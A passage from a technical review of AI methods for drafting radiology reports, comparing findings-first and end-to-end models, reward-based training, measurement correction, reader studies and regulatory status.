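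NV-Reason-CT learns to write out its reasoning and then improves through reinforcement learning. The model produces several outputs for the same scan, a program scores each one, and training raises the probability of outputs that score above the group's average. *Decoupling Perception from Generation for Agentic 3D CT Report Generation* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the scores cover abnormality prediction and the structure of the report. NV-Reason-CT comes within 0.036 of the decision-first model without a fixed set of yes-or-no answers, but it also trained on more scans.

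DCP-PD gives its report-writing model the predictions of an outside classifier called AnyMC3D. It is therefore a findings-first system, broadly like Fact-Flow, and its score is weak evidence about whether a model can do as well without an explicit list of findings.

The retrieval system, a 2026 competition entry, has no report decoder. An image classifier selects a report from the training data, and the system returns it. The text therefore describes another patient, and its details may be wrong in ways that the label score misses. The system still scores 0.618, which shows how much of this measure depends on classification alone. When the same team combined several classifiers and edited individual sentences, the score rose to 0.629, level with the decision-first model.

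The difference in test scans probably matters little, because the decision-first model scores 0.625 on the full set and 0.628 on the smaller one, which leaves out scans that do not show the chest. Differences between the models are harder to dismiss. For example, DCP-PD started from a network pretrained on CT scans, while Lee and colleagues adapted a general video model. The retrieval score lies inside the decision-first model's 95% interval of 0.614 to 0.640, so the order of the top two could easily be due to chance.

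### SelfCue: using a list and then removing it

Liang and colleagues designed SelfCue to narrow the perception–report gap. It drafts a report in four steps:

1. A small classifier, or probe, predicts the 18 findings from the report model's internal features.
2. The system puts every finding that scores at least 0.75 into a cue, such as "Findings to report: Atelectasis, Consolidation."
3. For each new word, the model calculates one set of scores with the cue in its prompt and another without it.
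4. The system combines the two sets and picks the word with the highest result.

If $\ell^{\text{cue}}$ and $\ell^{\text{plain}}$ are a word's scores with and without the cue, the combined score is

$$\tilde\ell = \ell^{\text{cue}} + \alpha\,(\ell^{\text{cue}} - \ell^{\text{plain}}).$$

Liang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1, which doubles the effect of the cue. Suppose the next word could be "consolidation" or "normal". Without the cue, "consolidation" scores 0.5 and "normal" scores 3.0. With the cue, they score 2.0 and 2.5, so "normal" still scores higher. Doubling the cue's effect raises "consolidation" to 3.5 and lowers "normal" to 2.0, so the report mentions the consolidation. In one of the paper's examples, the model left out a consolidation that was in the cue, and SelfCue restored it.

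The model first has to learn how to use a cue. Liang and colleagues trained it on prompts of which 30% had no cue, 35% had the correct findings, and 35% had findings with errors added at the probe's error rate, to prepare the model for the probe's mistakes.

SelfCue does not depend on the report model's inner layers. When Liang and colleagues ran the probe on the image encoder's output instead, no score changed by more than 0.008. SelfCue is in effect a findings-first system with a stronger way of making the report match the predicted findings.

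The last stage removes the list. SelfCue writes a report for every training scan, and a student model learns to write those reports from the scan alone. For a new patient, the student receives no cue and computes each word only once.

The probe must not be trained on the same scans it supplies cues for, because its predictions on them would be almost perfect. SelfCue's reports would then contain findings that the student could not recognise. Liang and colleagues therefore divided the training scans into five groups and produced the cues for each group with a probe trained on the other four. When they instead used correct labels with random errors added, the student's F1 fell by 0.151, and its reports mentioned 1.5 findings per scan instead of 2.3. Random errors are unrelated to the image, so the student cannot learn to predict when they will occur.

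Liang and colleagues tested three combinations of image encoder and language model. The last two columns of the table give errors per 100 real findings, estimated from the average precision and recall.

| Encoder and language model | Version | Macro-F1 | Omitted | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLIPRI, Llama-3.1-8B | Ordinary | 0.395 | 66 | 33 |
| | SelfCue | 0.481 | 55 | 33 |
| | Student | 0.462 | 57 | 31 |
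| VISD+CT-CLIP, Llama-3.1-8B | Ordinary | 0.408 | 64 | 35 |
| | SelfCue | 0.487 | 54 | 36 |
| | Student | 0.460 | 59 | 29 |
| COLIPRI, MedGemma-27B | Ordinary | 0.348 | 70 | 27 |
| | SelfCue | 0.481 | 52 | 36 |
| | Student | 0.472 | 58 | 29 |

The students kept 78%, 66% and 93% of the gain in F1. These shares are uncertain, because the ordinary model's F1 varied considerably during training. Liang and colleagues also chose SelfCue's settings on the scans they used for testing. When they chose the settings on separate patients and repeated the first experiment three times, the ordinary model's F1 averaged 0.424, SelfCue's 0.489 and the student's 0.463. On those figures, the student kept 60% of the gain.

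The students also balanced omissions against fabrications better than most of the findings-first CT models. They omitted 5 to 12 fewer findings per 100 than the ordinary models, while fabrications fell in two cases and rose by about two per 100 in the third. Fabrications rose in every matched chest CT comparison of findings-first generation.

Removing the cue makes the model less likely to repeat the probe's mistakes. When the cue named a finding that the patient did not have, SelfCue reported it 86% of the time. On the same scans and findings, the student reported it 58% of the time and the ordinary model 39%. The student has therefore learned some of the false findings in its training reports, though the ordinary model also often makes mistakes on these scans.

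SelfCue raised F1 by 0.086 over the ordinary model's 0.395, much less than the 0.235 that decision-first generation added to the 0.393 of Lee and colleagues' end-to-end control. The cues limit SelfCue's gain because they named 2.5 findings per scan, compared with 3.4 in the labels, and their own F1 was only 0.500. Lower thresholds raised the reports' F1 but reduced their GREEN score, so part of the difference comes from SelfCue's more cautious threshold. Lee and colleagues also retrained their image encoder, whereas Liang and colleagues left theirs unchanged.

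The student model is the best evidence that a model can draft reports without a list of findings and keep much of the benefit. Its improvement still depends on findings labels, because the probe that selected what its training reports would mention was trained on them.

### Rewards for correct findings

Another approach is to reward a model for the content of its finished report. In 2020, Miura and colleagues rewarded chest X-ray reports for containing the same medical terms as the reference report and for being logically consistent with it. In 2022, Delbrouck and colleagues based a reward on RadGraph.

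*Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combines such rewards with step-by-step inspection of the image. The system, ARIVE, first surveys the whole chest X-ray. It then selects a region such as the right lung, examines it, writes an interpretation, and repeats this for other regions before writing the report. The researchers trained it on 159,416 examples of this process, which a language model created from MIMIC-CXR reports using 29 anatomical regions.

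Reinforcement learning then rewards ARIVE for choosing the right regions, for agreeing with the reference's CheXbert labels in both its reasoning and its report, and for matching the reference's RadGraph content. Rare findings and regions count more in the reward. Huang and colleagues measured each stage on MIMIC-CXR, using tools that included SRR-BERT, a labeler that covers 55 labels.

| Training | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 | SRR-BERT F1 | GREEN |
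|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports only | 0.537 | 0.412 | 0.503 | 0.335 |
| With written reasoning | 0.545 | 0.412 | 0.487 | 0.314 |
| With reasoning and inspection | 0.550 | 0.410 | 0.501 | 0.320 |
| With rewards as well | 0.603 | 0.437 | 0.515 | 0.360 |

Most of the improvement came from the rewards. Inspecting the image made the reasoning more useful, but without the rewards the model did no better than report-only training on macro-F1 and did worse on GREEN. Huang and colleagues did not apply the rewards to the report-only model, so the experiment cannot show whether the inspection steps add anything to a model trained with the rewards.

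The rewards also inflate ARIVE's CheXbert scores, because ARIVE was trained to increase them. CheXbert micro-F1 rose by 0.066 from the report-only model to the full system, while SRR-BERT F1 and GREEN, which were not used as rewards, rose by 0.012 and 0.025. These smaller gains are better evidence that the reports improved.

A model that looks at the right region of an X-ray can still report the wrong finding. On a set of abnormal X-rays, removing the CheXbert reward for the final report lowered ARIVE's micro-F1 from 0.545 to 0.526, even though ARIVE located the relevant regions slightly better without it.

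ARIVE's reasoning also serves much the same purpose as a list. It states findings before ARIVE writes the report, but in prose instead of fixed labels. Huang and colleagues used a language model to compare the reasoning with the finished reports for 100 cases, and 92% of the 449 positive or uncertain findings in the reasoning appeared intact in the report.

### Comparisons, measurements and details

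Some errors have little to do with when the model selects its findings. For example, CheXTR's language-model writer often added invented comparisons with earlier scans.

RA-RRG, which selects short phrases for an X-ray and has GPT-4o combine them, almost eliminates this error. Park and colleagues compared it with a version that selected whole sentences from old reports. The word "unchanged" appeared in 73% of the reports written from sentences, 24% of PromptMRG's reports, and one of the 3,858 reports that RA-RRG wrote from phrases. The rate for "prior" fell from 24% with sentences to 1% with phrases. Both versions followed the same order of steps, so the improvement came from removing comparisons when the researchers extracted the phrases. Developers could similarly remove comparisons from the training text of an end-to-end model.

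The phrases made less difference to the findings. Average recall on CheXbert labels rose from 0.557 with sentences to 0.599 with phrases, while precision stayed at 0.49. RA-RRG still had the highest macro-F1 in its MIMIC-CXR comparison, 0.417 against 0.398 for the much larger Med-PaLM M. It trained in 18 hours on one GPU, while two comparable end-to-end systems each needed more than 200 GPU-hours. By the definition used here, RA-RRG is a findings-first system that lists its findings as phrases.

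Lists of findings usually lack measurements, so measurement errors need a different remedy. *FactCheXcker* (Heiman, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) corrects measurements after another model has written the report. A language model identifies each measurement to check and writes a short program that repeats it using specialised image tools. The system then inserts the new value into the report.

Heiman and colleagues tested FactCheXcker on breathing tubes, which accounted for 78% of the measurements in reports from 11 models. The important distance is from the tip of the tube to the carina, where the windpipe divides, and FactCheXcker treats 3 to 7 cm as correct. One tool checks whether a tube is present, another finds the tip and the carina, and the program converts the distance from pixels to centimetres. In one example, a draft put the tip 6 cm above the carina, and FactCheXcker corrected this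 to about 4 cm.

Across the 11 models, the average error fell by 58%, from 1.93 cm to 0.82 cm. (The paper gives the reduction as 135% because it divides the change by the corrected error instead of the original one.) The check also removed some mentions of tubes that did not exist, which raised the average precision of tube mentions from 0.49 to 0.65. The error rose for one model, RadFM, from 0.65 to 1.04 cm. RadFM rarely identified tubes correctly, so its figures probably come from very few cases.

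FactCheXcker edits only reports that already mention a tube, so it cannot add one that the draft omitted. When Heiman and colleagues ran it on every image, it recovered some missed tubes, but precision dropped significantly. FactCheXcker also needs a tool for each kind of measurement. It would not correct the size of the invented patient's 8 mm nodule, which the draft listed as 15 mm, because it has no tool for finding nodules yet.

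Rad-VL-JEPA, a system by Wang, Chen and colleagues, checks other details of a chest CT report. It starts with a real report from another patient whose scan looks similar. A language model then generates up to 12 questions about which findings are present and 12 about attributes such as location, and an image model selects the answers from a fixed bank. Claude Opus 5.5 edits only the sentences that the answers affect. On a test of attribute questions, the image model scored 67.7 out of 100, and the next best system scored 54.3. Checking these details addresses a weakness of short lists, although many of the answers are still wrong.

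Training rewards the language model for generating a question that corrects an error in the draft and penalizes it by the same amount for one that replaces a correct statement with a false one. Rare findings carry larger rewards and penalties. The system evaluates questions about findings against labels, so this method also depends on labels.

### Where the findings labels remain

Almost all these methods use explicit findings at some point, even those that do not give the writer a list.

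| Method | Where explicit findings enter |
|---|---|
| AbSteering | The model writes abnormalities before the report |
| NV-Reason-CT | Rewards for predicting abnormalities |
| DCP-PD and report retrieval | A classifier guides the writer or picks the report |
| SelfCue and its student | A probe's predictions shape the text, or the student's training reports |
| RA-RRG | Phrases that a program extracts from training reports |
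| ARIVE | CheXbert and RadGraph rewards |
| Rad-VL-JEPA | Answers about each finding, and rewards based on labels |
| FactCheXcker | Labels that train the tube detector |

The exception is *CWCD* (Srivastava, Bhosale and colleagues, 2026), a chest X-ray method that targets fabrications that come from language patterns. The model writes eight sections, such as "Pleura" and "Cardiovascular", independently of one another, so the words in the heart section cannot influence the lung section.

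CWCD also scores each word twice, once with the original X-ray and once with a copy in which it has masked the areas relevant to the section. It combines the two scores with the same formula as SelfCue, using the masked image in place of the prompt without a cue. If the heart is masked, for example, the formula favors words that are more likely when the heart is visible than when it is hidden. To avoid nonsense, CWCD considers only words that are already fairly probable with the full image.

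On 912 MIMIC-CXR images, CWCD had a precision of 0.686 on the SRR-BERT labels, compared with 0.655 for LLaVA-Rad, the model it builds on. Its recall was lower (0.611 compared with 0.634), and its F1 was almost the same (0.625 compared with 0.621). Writing the sections separately without masking gave an F1 of 0.626, so masking did not improve this score. Masking did raise RadGraph F1 slightly, from 0.273 to 0.280.

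The MIMIC-CXR test gave CWCD an unrealistic advantage because the masked areas came from radiologists' drawings and from recordings of where they looked while dictating, neither of which would exist for a new patient. On IU-Xray, Srivastava and colleagues used an automatic detector instead. Precision rose from 0.819 to 0.892, while recall fell from 0.838 to 0.826. By a rough calculation from these averages, fabrications fell from about 19 to 10 per 100 real findings, and omissions rose by about one. Decision-first generation on chest CT mainly reduces omissions, so the two methods address different errors.

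## Do radiologists find fewer errors, and what is known from clinical use?

A 2022 study of 60 reports seems to be the only one in which doctors counted the errors by hand. It found 23% fewer errors in reports written from predicted findings than in reports written directly from the image. Larger studies from 2025 and 2026 compare radiologists who start from an AI draft with those who don't, so they measure the effect of having a draft, regardless of whether the model predicted the findings first.

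### Doctors' error counts from 2022

Dalla Serra and colleagues asked two junior physicians to check drafts from their two-step system, which writes out triples such as "opacity located at base" before it writes the report. The physicians had two and three years of clinical experience, including reading chest X-ray reports. For each of 60 patients, they compared the radiologist's report with one draft from the two-step system and one from a baseline that wrote directly from the X-ray. They did not know which model had written which draft.

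| Kind of error | Baseline | Triples first | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrications | 101 | 66 | −35% |
| Omissions | 103 | 86 | −17% |
| Wrong details of a finding | 29 | 25 | −14% |
| Wrong impressions | 4 | 6 | +50% |
| Grammar | 3 | 1 | −67% |
| All errors | 240 | 184 | −23% |
| Critical errors (included above) | 31 | 22 | −29% |

A critical error is one that would significantly change the patient's care, such as a false finding of pneumonia that leads to antibiotics or a missed mass that might be cancer. Critical errors fell by only nine. If the two models were equally prone to critical errors and each error were independent, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The fall in fabrications is harder to attribute to chance. However, errors tend to cluster in the same reports, which makes all these differences less certain.

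The large drop in fabrications is surprising, because findings-first generation has mostly reduced omissions, rather than fabrications, when researchers scored it with labels. Dalla Serra and colleagues' precision and recall on 14 CheXpert labels fit that pattern, implying that omissions fell from 67 to 54 per 100 real findings while fabrications rose from about 55 to 61. Both results could be right, because the physicians could also count false statements about findings outside the 14 labels. However, they read far fewer reports.

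The comparison is also confounded, because the two-step system received the doctor's reason for ordering the X-ray and the baseline did not. This information raised the F1 of the triples from 0.275 to 0.307, so it may account for some of the reduction in errors. The physicians judged the drafts against the radiologist's report, without seeing the X-rays. On the ten cases that both physicians checked, their agreement was moderate (0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement).

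Even with the triples, the drafts averaged three errors each, with about one critical error for every three reports. Dalla Serra and colleagues concluded that the system was unsuitable for real diagnostic use. Both of its networks were small and trained from scratch, so these error rates are a poor guide to those of current models. The relative improvement may not carry over either, because a stronger baseline makes different errors.

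No later study seems to have repeated this comparison with blinded readers and a newer findings-first system. The controlled experiments from 2026 are much larger and better matched, but they rely on automatic scores.

### How radiologists rate unedited drafts

Readers have evaluated newer drafting systems, but these evaluations did not test whether predicting the findings first helps. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from Harrison.ai that drafts reports for X-rays of any body part, using the new image, earlier scans and the patient's history. It also summarises two reader evaluations of the model's predecessor, Harrison.Rad 1.

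In a 2026 study by Hong in the *American Journal of Roentgenology*, radiologists from three institutions in the United States and South Korea compared several models. Harrison.Rad 1 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 5.7%, compared with 10.8% for Gemini 2.5 and 19.3% for MAIRA-2. Participants in the 2025 Healthcare AI Challenge, which the American College of Radiology ran with the hospital group Mass General Brigham, made 2,840 evaluations of 117 cases. They judged 65.4% of Harrison.Rad 1's drafts clinically acceptable, compared with 79.6% of radiologists' reports.

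The gap was smaller in a large chest X-ray study summarised in the review *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*. Readers accepted 70.5% of AI drafts and 73.3% of radiologists' reports. They reported false findings in 11.3% of ratings of the AI drafts and 9.7% of ratings of the radiologists' reports, and missed findings in 18.5% and 17.8%, respectively. The review's count of false findings in the AI drafts would give 17.8% instead of 11.3%, but this is probably a copying error, because the same count appears for the radiologists' missed findings. The percentages come from repeated ratings of the same cases, so the effective sample is smaller than the 8,580 ratings.

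To test Harrison.Rad 1.5, Mall and colleagues built a mock version of a British radiology exam, with 16 sheets of 25 abnormal X-rays, and had a language model mark the answers. The fullest version of the system, HR1.5+, passed 10 of the 16 sheets, while GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 passed none. The comparison is probably unfair to these other models, because Mall and colleagues turned off GPT-5.4's reasoning and limited Claude's answers to 100 tokens, while allowing their own model 300.

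Results were less favourable on an older exam format, in which about half the X-rays are normal. HR1.5+ passed 15.7% of those sheets, compared with 24.3% for the simpler HR1.5. Mall and colleagues attribute this to HR1.5+ writing more detailed descriptions, which lose marks when there is no abnormality to describe. A model that passes an exam made up entirely of abnormal images may therefore still fabricate findings in healthy patients, who make up a large share of routine chest X-rays.

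HR1.5+ can consult Harrison.ai's other models, and the company's existing products detect fixed lists of findings. But the technical report's description of how HR1.5+ runs does not include a step that predicts a set of findings and then writes the draft from them, so its results are evidence about AI drafts in general rather than about predicting findings first.

### Reports that radiologists write with a draft

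In practice, a radiologist edits the draft before signing it, so the final report is the one that matters to the patient. The largest recent evaluation of final reports covered First Read, Aidoc's drafting system. According to Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026), specialist radiologists reviewed more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray cases without knowing which reports a colleague had written with First Read. They rated the reports on a scale adapted from RADPEER, a standard way for radiologists to score their agreement with a colleague's report.

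| | Without First Read | With First Read |
|---|---|---|
| CT: reviewer agreed with the report | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| CT: clinically significant discrepancy | 4.4% | 2.4% |
| Chest X-ray: reviewer agreed with the report | 93.9% | 96.2% |
| Chest X-ray: clinically significant discrepancy | 4.8% | 3.3% |

These differences amount to about 20 fewer significant discrepancies per 1,000 CT scans and 15 fewer per 1,000 X-rays. If confirmed, they matter more than any gain in F1, because they concern the reports that doctors would act on.

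Aidoc released the results itself on 30 November 2026 and calls the study preliminary. No full paper seems to be public, and it is unclear who ran or funded the study. The result also depends on how cases came to be read with or without First Read. If radiologists used it more often on simple scans, or if the more careful radiologists used it most, discrepancies would be lower with First Read even if the drafts had no effect.

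Aidoc says First Read interprets images directly to produce comprehensive drafts, but it is unclear from this description whether the system predicts an explicit set of findings before writing. The study therefore shows, at most, the effect of drafts, not of findings labels.

In a prospective trial reported in *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, one junior radiologist edited a draft from a model called Janus-Pro-CXR for each patient and another wrote a report without it, so both sets of reports covered the same cases. Reports written with drafts scored higher for quality (4.36 against 4.12) and for agreement on the RADPEER scale (4.30 against 4.14). Their quality scores also varied less (a standard deviation of 0.50 against 0.80), which suggests that the drafts helped most by preventing poor reports. The radiologists were junior,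 and a senior radiologist then corrected their reports, so the benefit to experienced readers could be smaller. Because the control group had no draft, the trial cannot show whether any step the model takes before writing made a difference.

AI drafts do not always improve report quality, even when they save time. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* describes a drafting model in live use at one institution, where its median drafting time was three seconds. Radiologists documented findings more efficiently when they used it, on 11,980 X-rays, but peer review of 800 studies found no significant difference in clinical accuracy. The model is a standard encoder-decoder with no documented findings list.

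Evidence that drafts save time is more plentiful:

| Source | Result with AI drafts |
|---|---|
| *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* | Median reporting time for chest X-rays fell from 2 minutes to 32 seconds |
| *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a review | In one study, reading time for chest X-rays fell from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds |
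| Hall (2026), in *Emerging Insights on Generative AI in Radiology, Clinical Governance and Post-Deployment Monitoring* | Efficiency rose by 20% on CT and about 31% on X-rays |

In the study that the review summarises, sensitivity also improved for several findings, rising from 84.3% to 90.8% for a widened central chest. But the corresponding author worked for the developer. The figures in Hall's article likewise come from a company insider, Nina Kottler of Mosaic Clinical Technologies, who bases them on eight million reports. Kottler also cites a 40% average improvement in "enhanced detection", but does not say how many of the additional detections were correct. None of these three accounts documents a findings-first system.

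### Regulatory status

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has not yet cleared First Read for routine use in the United States. Imaging Technology News reported in June that the agency had granted it Breakthrough Device Designation (*FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026). This status gives a developer closer contact with the agency and priority in its review, but not permission to sell the device. First Read's designation covers only chest X-rays, whereas its results above include CT. At the end of November, Aidoc still described the system as investigational.

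Harrison.ai makes its Harrison.Rad 1 and 1.5 models available for research. Mall and colleagues state that neither model has clearance or approval for clinical use in any jurisdiction, and that nobody should use them to guide patient care. Regulators may have cleared other drafting systems, and the rules may differ for software that a hospital builds for itself.

### How often do radiologists accept a wrong draft?

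The safety of a draft depends on whether the radiologist notices its mistakes, but the published results on these systems do not show how often radiologists accept wrong statements. Final reports provide only an upper limit. With First Read, reviewers found significant discrepancies in 2.4% of CT reports, so at most 2.4% contained a significant draft error that the radiologist accepted and the reviewer caught.

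To turn that limit into an acceptance rate, we would need to know how many of the drafts were wrong. If 10% of them contained a significant error, radiologists accepted at most 24% of the wrong drafts. If only 3% did, they could have accepted up to 80%. We therefore can't tell from the published figures how carefully radiologists checked the drafts.

The question is most pressing for X-rays that radiologists report as normal, for which the median reporting time in the turnaround study fell from 2 minutes to 12 seconds. Much of the saving must come from not having to dictate a routine text, and 12 seconds may be long enough to examine an X-ray. The review of human and AI interpretation describes another study in which radiologists took an average of 13.1 seconds to read a normal chest X-ray without AI. But the turnaround study measured time, not errors, so it cannot show whether radiologists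 missed more abnormalities in these X-rays.

Hospitals could measure acceptance after they introduce a system. Kottler describes using a language model to extract the findings from each radiologist's final report and compare them with the AI's output. This takes little enough effort to do for every patient, but when a radiologist accepts a fabricated nodule, the draft and the final report agree, and the case counts as a success. Kottler therefore proposes that radiologists also review a sample of cases, including ones where the two agree. Reviewing the cases that agree would reveal accepted errors, but the sample would have to be large if such errors are rare.

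### Would links to the image make errors easier to catch?

CheXTR links each finding on its list to a region of the image, which a radiologist could use to check the draft. Seibold and colleagues compared these regions with boxes that radiologists had drawn around findings in VinDr-CXR and in 164 MIMIC-CXR images from the MS-CXR collection. The table shows how many of the boxed findings each model detected, and how often the model's region for a detected finding contained the centre of the radiologist's box.

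| | MS-CXR: findings named | Region contains centre | VinDr-CXR: findings named | Region contains centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXTR | 80% | 100% | 39% | 96% |
| MAIRA-2 | 71% | 91% | 31% | 87% |
| CheXOne | 66% | 94% | 32% | 79% |
| CheXagent-2 | 67% | 76% | 28% | 80% |
| Usual location of each finding | All supplied | 94% | All supplied | 65% |

The last row shows a baseline that is given the findings that are present and places each one where that kind of finding usually occurs, without using the image. This baseline is right 94% of the time on MS-CXR, so CheXTR's perfect score there is weak evidence that its regions depend on the patient. The VinDr-CXR results are much better evidence, because the baseline scores only 65% there and CheXTR scores 96%.

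CheXTR's regions are parts of the anatomy, so they can be much larger than the abnormality. Seibold and colleagues also measured overlap, which is the area shared by the region and the box divided by the total area they cover. Their scores on VinDr-CXR imply an average overlap of roughly 0.33 for the findings CheXTR named and 0.44 for those CheXagent-2 named. CheXagent-2's regions therefore fit the abnormalities it names more tightly, although CheXTR's more often include the right spot.

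Such a link could save time when a finding is fabricated. If a draft reports a nodule in the upper left lung, the radiologist can go straight to that region and check. But the link is not evidence that the nodule exists. Every patient has an upper left lung, so CheXTR can highlight it just as precisely whether the nodule is real or fabricated, and a radiologist in a hurry might take the highlight as confirmation.

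Links help less with omissions, because a finding that is missing from the list has no link. On VinDr-CXR, 61% of the boxed findings were missing. Showing candidates that the system nearly reported could reduce the problem. In one of Seibold and colleagues' examples, CheXTR left out congestion in the blood vessels of the lungs because its score was just too low. The reference report did not mention congestion either, but on another image the rejected candidate might be the finding that the draft missed. Checking the extra candidates would take time, so the benefit would depend on how many of them were real.

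Seibold and colleagues assume that people can verify a report more easily when each finding is linked to a place on the image. However, their test compares regions with boxes, and nobody seems to have tested CheXTR's links with radiologists at work. A direct test would be to give radiologists drafts with known fabrications and omissions, show only half of the radiologists the linked list, and count the errors that remain in the reports they sign.
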